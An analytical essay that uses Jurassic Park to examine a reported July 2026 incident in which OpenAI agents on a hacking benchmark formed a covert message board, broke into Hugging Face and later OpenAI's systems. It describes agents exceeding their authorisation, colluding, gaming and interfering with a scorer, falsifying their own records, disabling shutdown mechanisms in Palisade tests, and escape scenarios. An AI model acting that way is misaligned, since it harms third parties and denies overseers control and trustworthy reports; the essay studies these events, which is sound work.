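Jeffrey Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI systems. TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) reports an interview in which he said researchers are having a "clever girl" moment as agents work out how to get around the fences.

The line "Clever girl" comes from Muldoon, the game warden in the film. Early on, he explains that the raptors used to attack their electric fence at feeding time, but never in the same place twice, because they were testing it for weaknesses and remembered where they had already tried. Later, with the power off and the raptors loose, he stalks one through the undergrowth. As he takes aim, a second raptor appears beside him. He realises it has been hunting him and says "Clever girl" before it kills him.

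By analogy with this scene, a barrier that has stopped an AI agent's every attempt so far may not stop the next one, because the agent learns something from each failure. The people in charge may not find out how much it has learned until it succeeds.

Palisade's own experiments give some support to the idea that models work against their limits. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* describes tests in which models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to continue with their goals, even after researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. These tests show resistance to a control, which is not quite the same as learning from repeated failures. *Former Anthropic security leader warns AI agents are becoming too autonomous* (Cirrone, 2026) reports Ladish's view that there is no reliable way to keep agents in check.

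In the film, though, the raptors escape their pen because the staff turn off the power, not by testing the fence. Muldoon dies because he underestimates them once they are out. The scene is a better warning against overconfidence around a clever animal than an example of one defeating a fence.

### Who plays which part

Few of these people say what each part of the park stands for. JW does this most fully, in a post that the online forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing. A pairing counts as defended in the table if someone gives a reason why the two things are alike.

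| In the story | AI counterpart | Who makes the pairing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | AI agents | Ladish, in TMZ; Stanley; JW | Both pursue a built-in urge by whatever route is open |
| Fences | Sandboxes and other technical limits | Ladish, in TMZ; Stanley; JW | Both look secure until something finds a way round them |
| Owner (Hammond) | Heads of AI companies | Berenson; tmonster | Both put speed and investors ahead of caution |
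| Park | A business's systems in which agents work | JW | **Not defended** |
| Insider (Nedry) | Any single point of failure, such as a leaked access key | JW | **Not defended** as a match for a person |

JW's choice of what the park represents is questionable because most businesses that use agents did not make the underlying models, whereas InGen made its own animals. A developer's internal testing environment would be a closer match because its makers run it and, like the park, it has not opened to the public.

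JW's argument about Nedry is that one compromised system brought down all the park's defences. That is a fair criticism of the park's design, but it replaces a man who had a grudge and a plan with a technical fault, such as a leaked access key. Nobody in the table proposes a human counterpart to Nedry, although his sabotage let the tyrannosaur out. Leaving him out makes the animals look much more responsible for their escape than they are.

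These comparisons rarely mention the counting error either. One exception is a draft post by tmonster, *Is AI our Jurassic Park*. tmonster suggests that the park's staff tested only what programmers call the "happy path", the case in which everything goes as expected, and asks what it would mean for AI to start "breeding". That question could help someone design safety tests, but they would first need to decide what to count.

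Ladish's account of agents is largely about what they do together, but none of the pairings covers what the animals do together. According to TMZ, he also said that agents had given themselves names, formed "pecking orders", exchanged messages on hidden boards and helped one another get past their sandboxes. TMZ's article paraphrases a video interview, so "pecking orders" may be the reporter's phrase. It could also mean two quite different things: that some agents give way to others, or that some assign work to others. Biologists first used the term to describe which hens give way to which. The film's raptors have something similar, since Muldoon says that the dominant female took over the group and killed all but two of the others.

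A column in Stuff (2026), a South African technology outlet, also links the dinosaurs to AI agents organising among themselves. It describes the scene in which a character says that everyone is safe unless the raptors work out how to open doors, and a raptor then turns a door handle. The column quotes Eric Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who described the company's own agents as "collaborating and delegating tasks to one another". *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covers those agents' covert cooperation before the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

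How agents are organised also affects whether they can learn about their fences in the way Ladish suggests. A raptor remembers where it last attacked. An agent can learn from its failures during a run, but the model behind it usually doesn't change, so the next run starts without that knowledge unless something has saved it. A message board that later runs can read would save it.

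## What did OpenAI's agents do in July 2026?

OpenAI's agents had a message board of this kind in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used it to exchange notes, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

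### A test with broken questions

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agent submits the flag to prove that it succeeded. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method.

Some of ExploitGym's tasks unintentionally have no solution, because a flaw can be real and still not help in reaching the flag. In one task, the flaw affected only output that the program then threw away, so exploiting it could reveal nothing. METR estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

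From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, many with enough computing budget to run for days. Each had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied it. That service did not isolate its users from one another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never planned to release the internal model and had deactivated it.

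OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack, though it did not test this. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what the public version of Sol would do with its filters on.

### From a request for help to a break-in

The times below are in UTC, and METR had to reconstruct many of them, so they are approximate.

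By 17:00 on 8 July, some agents were leaving one another messages through the internal service, as others had done during training since May. The main message board began separately that night. An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible. It noticed traces of other agents on the service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning when it found the messages.

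Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to an agent that had the same task and a larger budget, and that agent then directed much of the others' work. Agents also got fuller internet access by taking over an outside company's sandbox. The next morning, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. METR mentions two that worked, while OpenAI counts fourteen in all. Some agents asked for access to private datasets, and a few got it.

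The attack itself began at about 04:40 on 11 July, when the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to release data that should have stayed private. Another agent did the same and posted instructions, and over the next few hours hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. At about 16:00, one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the group spread further into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

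At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, writes that Hugging Face could only overcome the attack because so many agents had disappeared. That goes further than METR, which found only that activity had already fallen a long way before the lockout.

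If OpenAI ended those runs, it did so without knowing about the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruders had affected its data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls what followed "a stunning turn of events". An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which had meanwhile broken further into the company's research systems. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

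The board's 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or nearly sixty each. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000, the board's users made up 6%. Nobody knows what the others would have done if they had found the board.

The 700 attackers were a little under 60% of the board's users, but that figure understates the agents' willingness to join, because some runs had ended before the attack and others started late. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly.

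### Why Hugging Face?

The agents had been able to produce the answer to any task for about two days before the attack, so early reports were wrong to assume that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Casey Newton, who had made this mistake himself, corrected it in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

The agents lacked a way to get those answers accepted. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and most of the evidence about what the agents believed or wanted comes from this text. Many agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also check the record of each run and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Once the calculated flag had appeared in an agent's record, the others called that agent "poisoned", and they sometimes warned newcomers not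 to look at their own flags.

An agent with an impossible task therefore seemed bound to fail, because it couldn't get the flag in the intended way and expected the scorer to reject a flag it got in any other way. The agents worked on several ways around this, including swapping the target for an easier one, falsifying their own records and interfering with the scoring. To help with this, they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, perhaps in records of other runs.

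But OpenAI had not set up its scorer to read the records, so the check the agents feared didn't exist, and METR believes that any agent could have passed just by handing in the calculated flag. The mistake was understandable, given the warning in the instructions, and hard to correct. The staff of Jurassic Park could have typed a larger number into their counting program at any time, but an agent's run ended when it handed in its answer, so it couldn't see the result and tell the others.

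Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. Forlini reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% of the benchmark. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the rest (0.93/0.22 divided by 0.07/0.78). Time may explain part of the gap, because an agent that solves its task quickly stops before it has much reason to look around.

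To study motives more closely, METR had AI models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several labels:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
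| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Eighty-nine of the agents were looking for solutions or for records of other runs, so Newton's correction does not mean that the agents had no interest in solutions. When METR asked for each agent's main motive, the answer was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another run's record to study how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on solutions. It describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host "solutions relevant to their assigned evaluation tasks", among other things.

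Some agents had no clear plan. One of them, the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, had reasoned that logs from earlier agents might contain something new, even if all of those agents had failed.

The agents often recognised that they lacked permission. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a few others that held back from particular steps. It also searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

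### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days originally planned. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, each the record of one run, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample favoured agents that had taken part, so it was poor for judging how common the behaviour was. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

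The investigators also had a copy of the board, which they used to check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Kahn describes the missing part as logs that OpenAI failed to preserve. METR attributes it partly to sandboxes that reset during a run.

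Three people could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made some serious errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Kahn quotes a post in which Greenblatt called the AI analysis "often missing key details, wrong" and hard to understand.

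Sol had also been involved in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol did not make clear in its write-up that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

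The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, because agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 of them. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, which is only partly reassuring because skilful falsification would be harder to spot.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board comes mainly from a text search, and the number of messages from sorting the board's entries by format, so neither depends much on Sol's judgement. The evidence that the agents had early success in calculating flags is also fairly strong, because they discussed it in messages that the investigators quote. The breakdown of motives is less reliable, because it depends on an AI model's reading of long and cryptic reasoning, and the investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail.

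### How independent was it?

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the later break-ins at OpenAI. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders have to rely on METR's description.

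Kahn thinks the public should know why OpenAI imposed such tight limits. He cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation this way. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, accept that the break-in was less severe than a plane crash. But in comments reported by Common Dreams, they say government investigators can compel a company to hand over evidence after a crash, while no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do that for the break-in. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident needed OpenAI's consent.

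METR wants more access than it had. It argues that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The investigators say that they took no payment from OpenAI and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back and supplying more data when they found gaps. The free computing they received was not unusual, since METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens".

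In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. This influence is a better reason for caution than the free computing, but it casts more doubt on the report's tone and emphasis than on its numbers. Many of the findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, so the investigators did not leave out everything it might have disliked. The restricted scope is a bigger problem, because even a completely candid report on those seven questions could not explain why the agents behaved this way or what they did after 13 July.

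## Did the agents' cooperation emerge, or was it trained in?

OpenAI's public account of the incident has a section headed "A message board emerges". Some critics object that nothing emerged, because OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to collaborate. The disagreement is partly about the word "emergent", which has at least three meanings, some of which fit the agents' cooperation better than others.

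| Meaning of "emergent" | The dinosaurs' breeding | The agents' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The designers did not specify it | Yes. InGen made every animal female to prevent it | Yes for the message board, though OpenAI trained its models to collaborate in other settings |
| It belongs to the group and not to any member | Hardly. Each animal changes sex on its own | Partly. The group got results that a lone agent probably could not |
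| Nobody predicted it | InGen did not. Malcolm predicted that the animals would spread, but not how | Apparently nobody did before May 2026, but some OpenAI staff had seen it by July |

These meanings can come apart. A traffic jam belongs to the whole line of cars, for example, but any commuter can predict one.

The agents are a better example of group-level emergence than the dinosaurs. Breeding takes two animals, but a biologist who learned that one female could turn male would expect others to do the same. METR found that the group of agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For instance, no agent could see what happened after it submitted its answer, so some arranged for data about the scorer to reach the message board afterwards, where agents that were still running could use it. That experiment needs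 at least two agents. METR is less sure about the other milestones, and it could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter test. Suppose that the behaviour of two agents, *X*₁ and *X*₂, carries information about an outcome *Y*. They divide that information into four parts:

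I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

An observer can get redundant information from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only by looking at both together. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light comes on if the coins differ. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the light, but seeing both tells you whether it will come on, so all of the information (one bit) is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas would call a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries some synergistic information about the outcome that matters. Their test doesn't depend on who designed the group or why, so cooperation can be trained in and still be emergent at the level of the group.

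### From a stray file to a message board

The best argument that the cooperation emerged is that nobody asked for it. OpenAI gave the agents separate tasks and meant to keep them apart.

OpenAI's technical report traces the first messages to training runs in May 2026. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. While looking for a way around the restriction, it happened to leave a file on the shared service that supplied software. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It wasn't hopeful, and in its written reasoning it considered asking whether anyone had found the file, "but likely no".

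The next day, other agents began finding notes like this, and over time they added their own. They didn't need to hack anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software. By 26 May, agents were using information from the notes to help them reach the internet.

OpenAI cleared this board in early July as a side effect of rebuilding the service after an outage. Agents made another on 8 July by a different method. The May notes look spontaneous. The July board looks less so, because the agents that built it ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, and clearing that board did not remove anything the model had learned from its notes.

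### What the model learned in training

The technical report describes the internal model as "trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities". OpenAI's official collaboration tool lets an agent start a few subagents, assign them parts of a job and exchange information with them. In July, agents with unrelated tasks worked together without this tool.

OpenAI attributes the agents' cooperation to "generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool". The model had learned that working with other agents helped when the tool was available, and it applied that lesson when the tool was missing. OpenAI also found rare cases in training of agents improvising their own channels, which it says was "then reinforced during training".

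In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. If an agent gets its answer from another agent's note, training can reinforce reading notes along with giving the right answer, even though nobody decided that it should. "Trained in" is therefore also ambiguous, because it can describe both intended and unintended effects of training. OpenAI deliberately trained the model to collaborate, and if its account is right, training also unintentionally taught the model to improvise communication channels.

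Persistence probably also contributed. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

The evidence for OpenAI's account is incomplete. When the company searched the records of one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, while more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. If training had simply rewarded contact between agents, one might expect the overall rate to rise too. No outsider has checked the explanation, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. A better test would be to retrain the same model without the collaboration tool and see whether it still left notes.

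### Blaming the system

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the kind of system that OpenAI was running. He calls an agent a "prompt loop" because it keeps prompting a model for its next step. He argues that a company that chains thousands of these steps together without supervising any of them should expect the system to drift from its intended goal. He thinks companies should stop running such experiments.

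Newport originally explained the "swarm" as a way of keeping prompts short, but the group in July did not form that way. A long task produces an ever longer prompt, which can confuse the model. Many coding agents avoid this by having the main loop give one step to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt and sends back only its result. After readers objected, Newport added a correction on 1 September 2026, saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops that did little or no delegating. He also reported other commentators' point that the model's tuning for cooperation might have made the messages "somewhat expected".

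The correction withdraws Newport's explanation of how the group formed but doesn't affect his complaint about unsupervised agents. He called the messages between unrelated loops the "most unexpected and cool part" of the incident. His position is a little like Malcolm's, in that he thinks the system was bound to misbehave but was surprised by how it did.

One of Newport's readers described the agents' hierarchical cooperation as an emergent capability. A second quoted OpenAI's sentence about collaboration training and asked why anyone should call the result emergent when the company had designed the model to collaborate. This reader preferred the word "surprising". The first replied that handing tasks to subagents is nothing new, but that here hundreds of agents with different goals had organised themselves without a manager, and it wasn't obvious that models could do that. Both could be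 right, since the first was asking what the group could do and the second what OpenAI had designed. Another comment suggested that OpenAI had set up the whole situation deliberately, but its only evidence was how conveniently the impossible tasks and the shared service coincided.

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames lax restrictions, as well as reporters who repeat the industry's claims about how powerful its agents are. He argues that OpenAI either permitted access to Hugging Face or built inadequate barriers. His point about barriers is fair, since OpenAI admits that its controls fell short. But weak barriers explain only how the agents got out and found one another, not why they then helped one another. METR reports that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated, so Higgins is wrong to write that they were coordinating "as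 they were instructed to do".

### Cooperation in controlled conditions

Several experiments have examined how language models coordinate when nobody directs them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by groups of 24 agents. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a "name", a single letter, from a list of ten. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five turns, but the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a larger group.

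Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. But with three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on a single name by about round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some names won more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no significant preference on their first turn. The researchers call this a collective bias, and it looks like a property of the group. But each agent was biased in how it responded to its past, which a test of its first move could not reveal. In a version with only two names, M and Q, agents chose M 85% of the time after one particular mixed history. After the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A neutral agent would have had the same percentage in both cases.

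A different objection, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025), is that the models may be reproducing something from their training data, and that the rules of the game already favour any name that has produced a match. The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that these rules are standard for the naming game, and that the objection overlooks both the collective bias and their finding that a small, committed minority could overturn an established name. Training on text about naming games might teach a model that players usually converge, but this wouldn't obviously lead it to favour one letter over another.

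The naming game rewards agreement directly, so it can't show whether agents will look for partners when nobody rewards them for doing so. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) set a harder problem in which agreeing was not enough. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond by adding one, the total rises by ten and may overshoot, so some agents need to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

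Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first condition used plain instructions, the second added a personality for each agent, and the third also told agents to "think about what other agents might do". Riedl found synergy in all three, but only the groups told to think about other agents settled into stable, complementary roles that served the shared goal.

Even so, those groups did not reach the target significantly more often than the rest. The evidence of synergy also depends on pooling the groups. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. Riedl cautions that the study used a single task, and that synergy occurs in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought.

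Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues came closer to the situation at OpenAI in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026). They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. No prompt mentioned other agents, and the instructions presented the store as each agent's own, but all four shared it. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation, so neither of the agents given them could finish without a number the other had worked out.

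Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 trials. When the researchers deleted the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", the figure fell to 1 in 50. They got the same two figures in a second version of the experiment, which a colleague had built independently, working from a written description. When they gave each agent a truly private store, the pair never solved the shared problem.

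The deleted clause didn't mention teamwork and only prompted the agents to check the store again, by which time the missing number had appeared. Entries were unsigned, so an agent could use another's number without realising that other agents existed. This supports Newport's and Higgins's emphasis on how people set systems up, because a shared store and a routine instruction were enough to produce a simple kind of cooperation. Training may also have played a role, since the models differed greatly in whether they wrote down their intermediate results at all.

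Asking for help also requires an agent to suppose that someone might answer. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of this step of the incident with publicly available models. The researchers gave an agent a task with a missing file and placed simulated notes from other agents nearby. The models seldom asked for help, but they asked much more often when a line in the prompt said that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. The researchers acknowledge that this line is only a rough substitute for training, and that the result depends heavily on which notes an agent finds. Still, the result fits OpenAI's explanation better than the idea that any capable model would have behaved the same way.

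### Frog DNA and collaboration training

The evidence suggests that training inclined the agents to cooperate and that the shared service gave them the opportunity. If so, the comparison with Jurassic Park may fit better than its critics allow. InGen used frog DNA to fill gaps in the dinosaurs' genome, but that DNA also let females become males, so the animals could breed. Similarly, OpenAI trained its models to collaborate so that they could divide up a job, but the training also led agents to contact others that the company wanted to keep apart. The collaboration training doesn't show that OpenAI planned the message board, just as the frog DNA doesn't show that InGen planned the breeding.

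The parallel is still loose, because InGen used frog DNA for reasons unrelated to breeding, while OpenAI was deliberately training its agents to cooperate, and they did so where they weren't meant to. It would be closer if InGen had bred raptors to hunt in pairs to entertain visitors, then found them calling to raptors in other paddocks. OpenAI's training also seems to have strengthened the unintended cooperation, as though InGen had unknowingly kept breeding from the animals most likely to change sex.

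InGen could have filled the gaps in the dinosaur DNA with bird DNA instead of frog DNA, but OpenAI wants its models to collaborate, so it has to teach them when not to. The company says it is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Unintended but foreseeable

An effect can be unintended and still foreseeable, as California is arguing in court. On 16 November 2026, state attorney general Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, including deceiving the public about the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta's office says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested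 the technology without adequate safeguards (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Probably nobody at OpenAI had imagined 700 agents breaking into Hugging Face for clues about a scorer. But in negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than the exact way it came about. California is suing under a different law, but the distinction is useful here. OpenAI had several warnings that its agents might get past their limits and work together:

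- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** staff investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

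The records of the May training runs contained an even closer precedent. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file tried to use a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time.

OpenAI says in its defence that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the messages mattered. That makes the failure easier to understand, but unlike InGen's staff, who misread a graph of heights, some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public account it wrote "should have", which concedes much more.

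The suit also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it accuses the company of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. Those details would matter because only incidents before the attack could have served as warnings. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a reasonable objection to being singled out, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because a problem every lab faces is easier to anticipate.

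## Did the agents escape in the way the dinosaurs do?

A dinosaur that reaches the Costa Rican mainland in Crichton's novel has left the island and can live without its keepers. Journalists use "escape" more loosely for AI agents. A photo caption in Forlini's article says that OpenAI's agents "escaped its control" in July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* warns that AI companies can't guarantee that agents won't "escape their testing environments". But Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, says the attack suggests that an AI escape "could be on the horizon", which implies that it hadn't happened yet. These writers may agree about the facts but use "escape" for different events.

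### Where is an agent?

Unlike a raptor, an agent can act in one place while the computation that controls it runs in another. Training produces a model's weights, which are numbers that the developer stores as files. To run an agent, the developer loads the weights onto chips in a data centre, and the chips calculate what the agent should do next. The resulting action may take effect on a computer in another country. In July, the agents' actions affected Hugging Face, but as far as anyone has shown, the weights and the calculations stayed on OpenAI's computers.

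Escape also works differently for software. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a copy of a model could exist elsewhere with nothing missing from the original location. Finding and deleting that copy would not prove that there were no others.

News reports use "escape" for at least four events:

| Event | Did it happen in the 2026 incident? |
|---|---|
| Agents reach a network that their operator meant to close to them | Yes, from May onwards |
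| Agents run commands on someone else's machines | Yes, including at Hugging Face |
| Agents copy the model itself elsewhere | Nobody has published evidence that they did, but METR did not investigate the days after 13 July |
| Agents keep operating without the developer's computers or consent | They did things OpenAI had not agreed to, but on its computers. Nobody has shown that any ran elsewhere |

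An agent can do the things in the first two rows from wherever it is already running. Only a copied model would resemble an escaped animal, and only if the copy had a computer to run on.

OpenAI's agents seem to have left traces online well beyond Hugging Face. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But these traces are messages, which can't do anything once the agents that wrote and read them have stopped.

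The agents' presence on other people's machines was also limited. At Hugging Face, they installed a small program that contained no AI model, so it depended on agents at OpenAI for new instructions. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that during the attack the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data.

### Inside OpenAI after 13 July

On the day Hugging Face locked the agents out, the agents regained administrator control of the shared service at OpenAI that supplied their software. Over the next six days, agents broke further into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two break-ins on 19 July. In one, agents took control of the machine running their sandbox and then moved on to other machines connected to it.

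In the other, agents running on a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to make themselves administrators of the shared service again, then took full control of a cluster of research computers that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that agents reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

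The leftover key means that stopping an agent's run doesn't necessarily stop its effects. One group of agents had made the break-in easier for another group, which ran on a differently trained model.

METR's investigation covered nothing after 13 July. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check its understanding of what the agents did in its network, but those advisers were working for OpenAI. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* protested that the AIs "became cluster admins for god's sake!" and asked why METR's investigation had left that out. The question is fair, because the agents would have had the best chance to copy the model or start hidden runs in the days after 13 July.

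None of the sixteen events in OpenAI's public timeline is a theft of weights. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule one out. The agents could also have set up lasting runs of their own inside OpenAI. Patel doubts that they did either, "because we'd see the fires from space by now". This argument is weak, because a copy that was trying to stay hidden would avoid causing visible damage.

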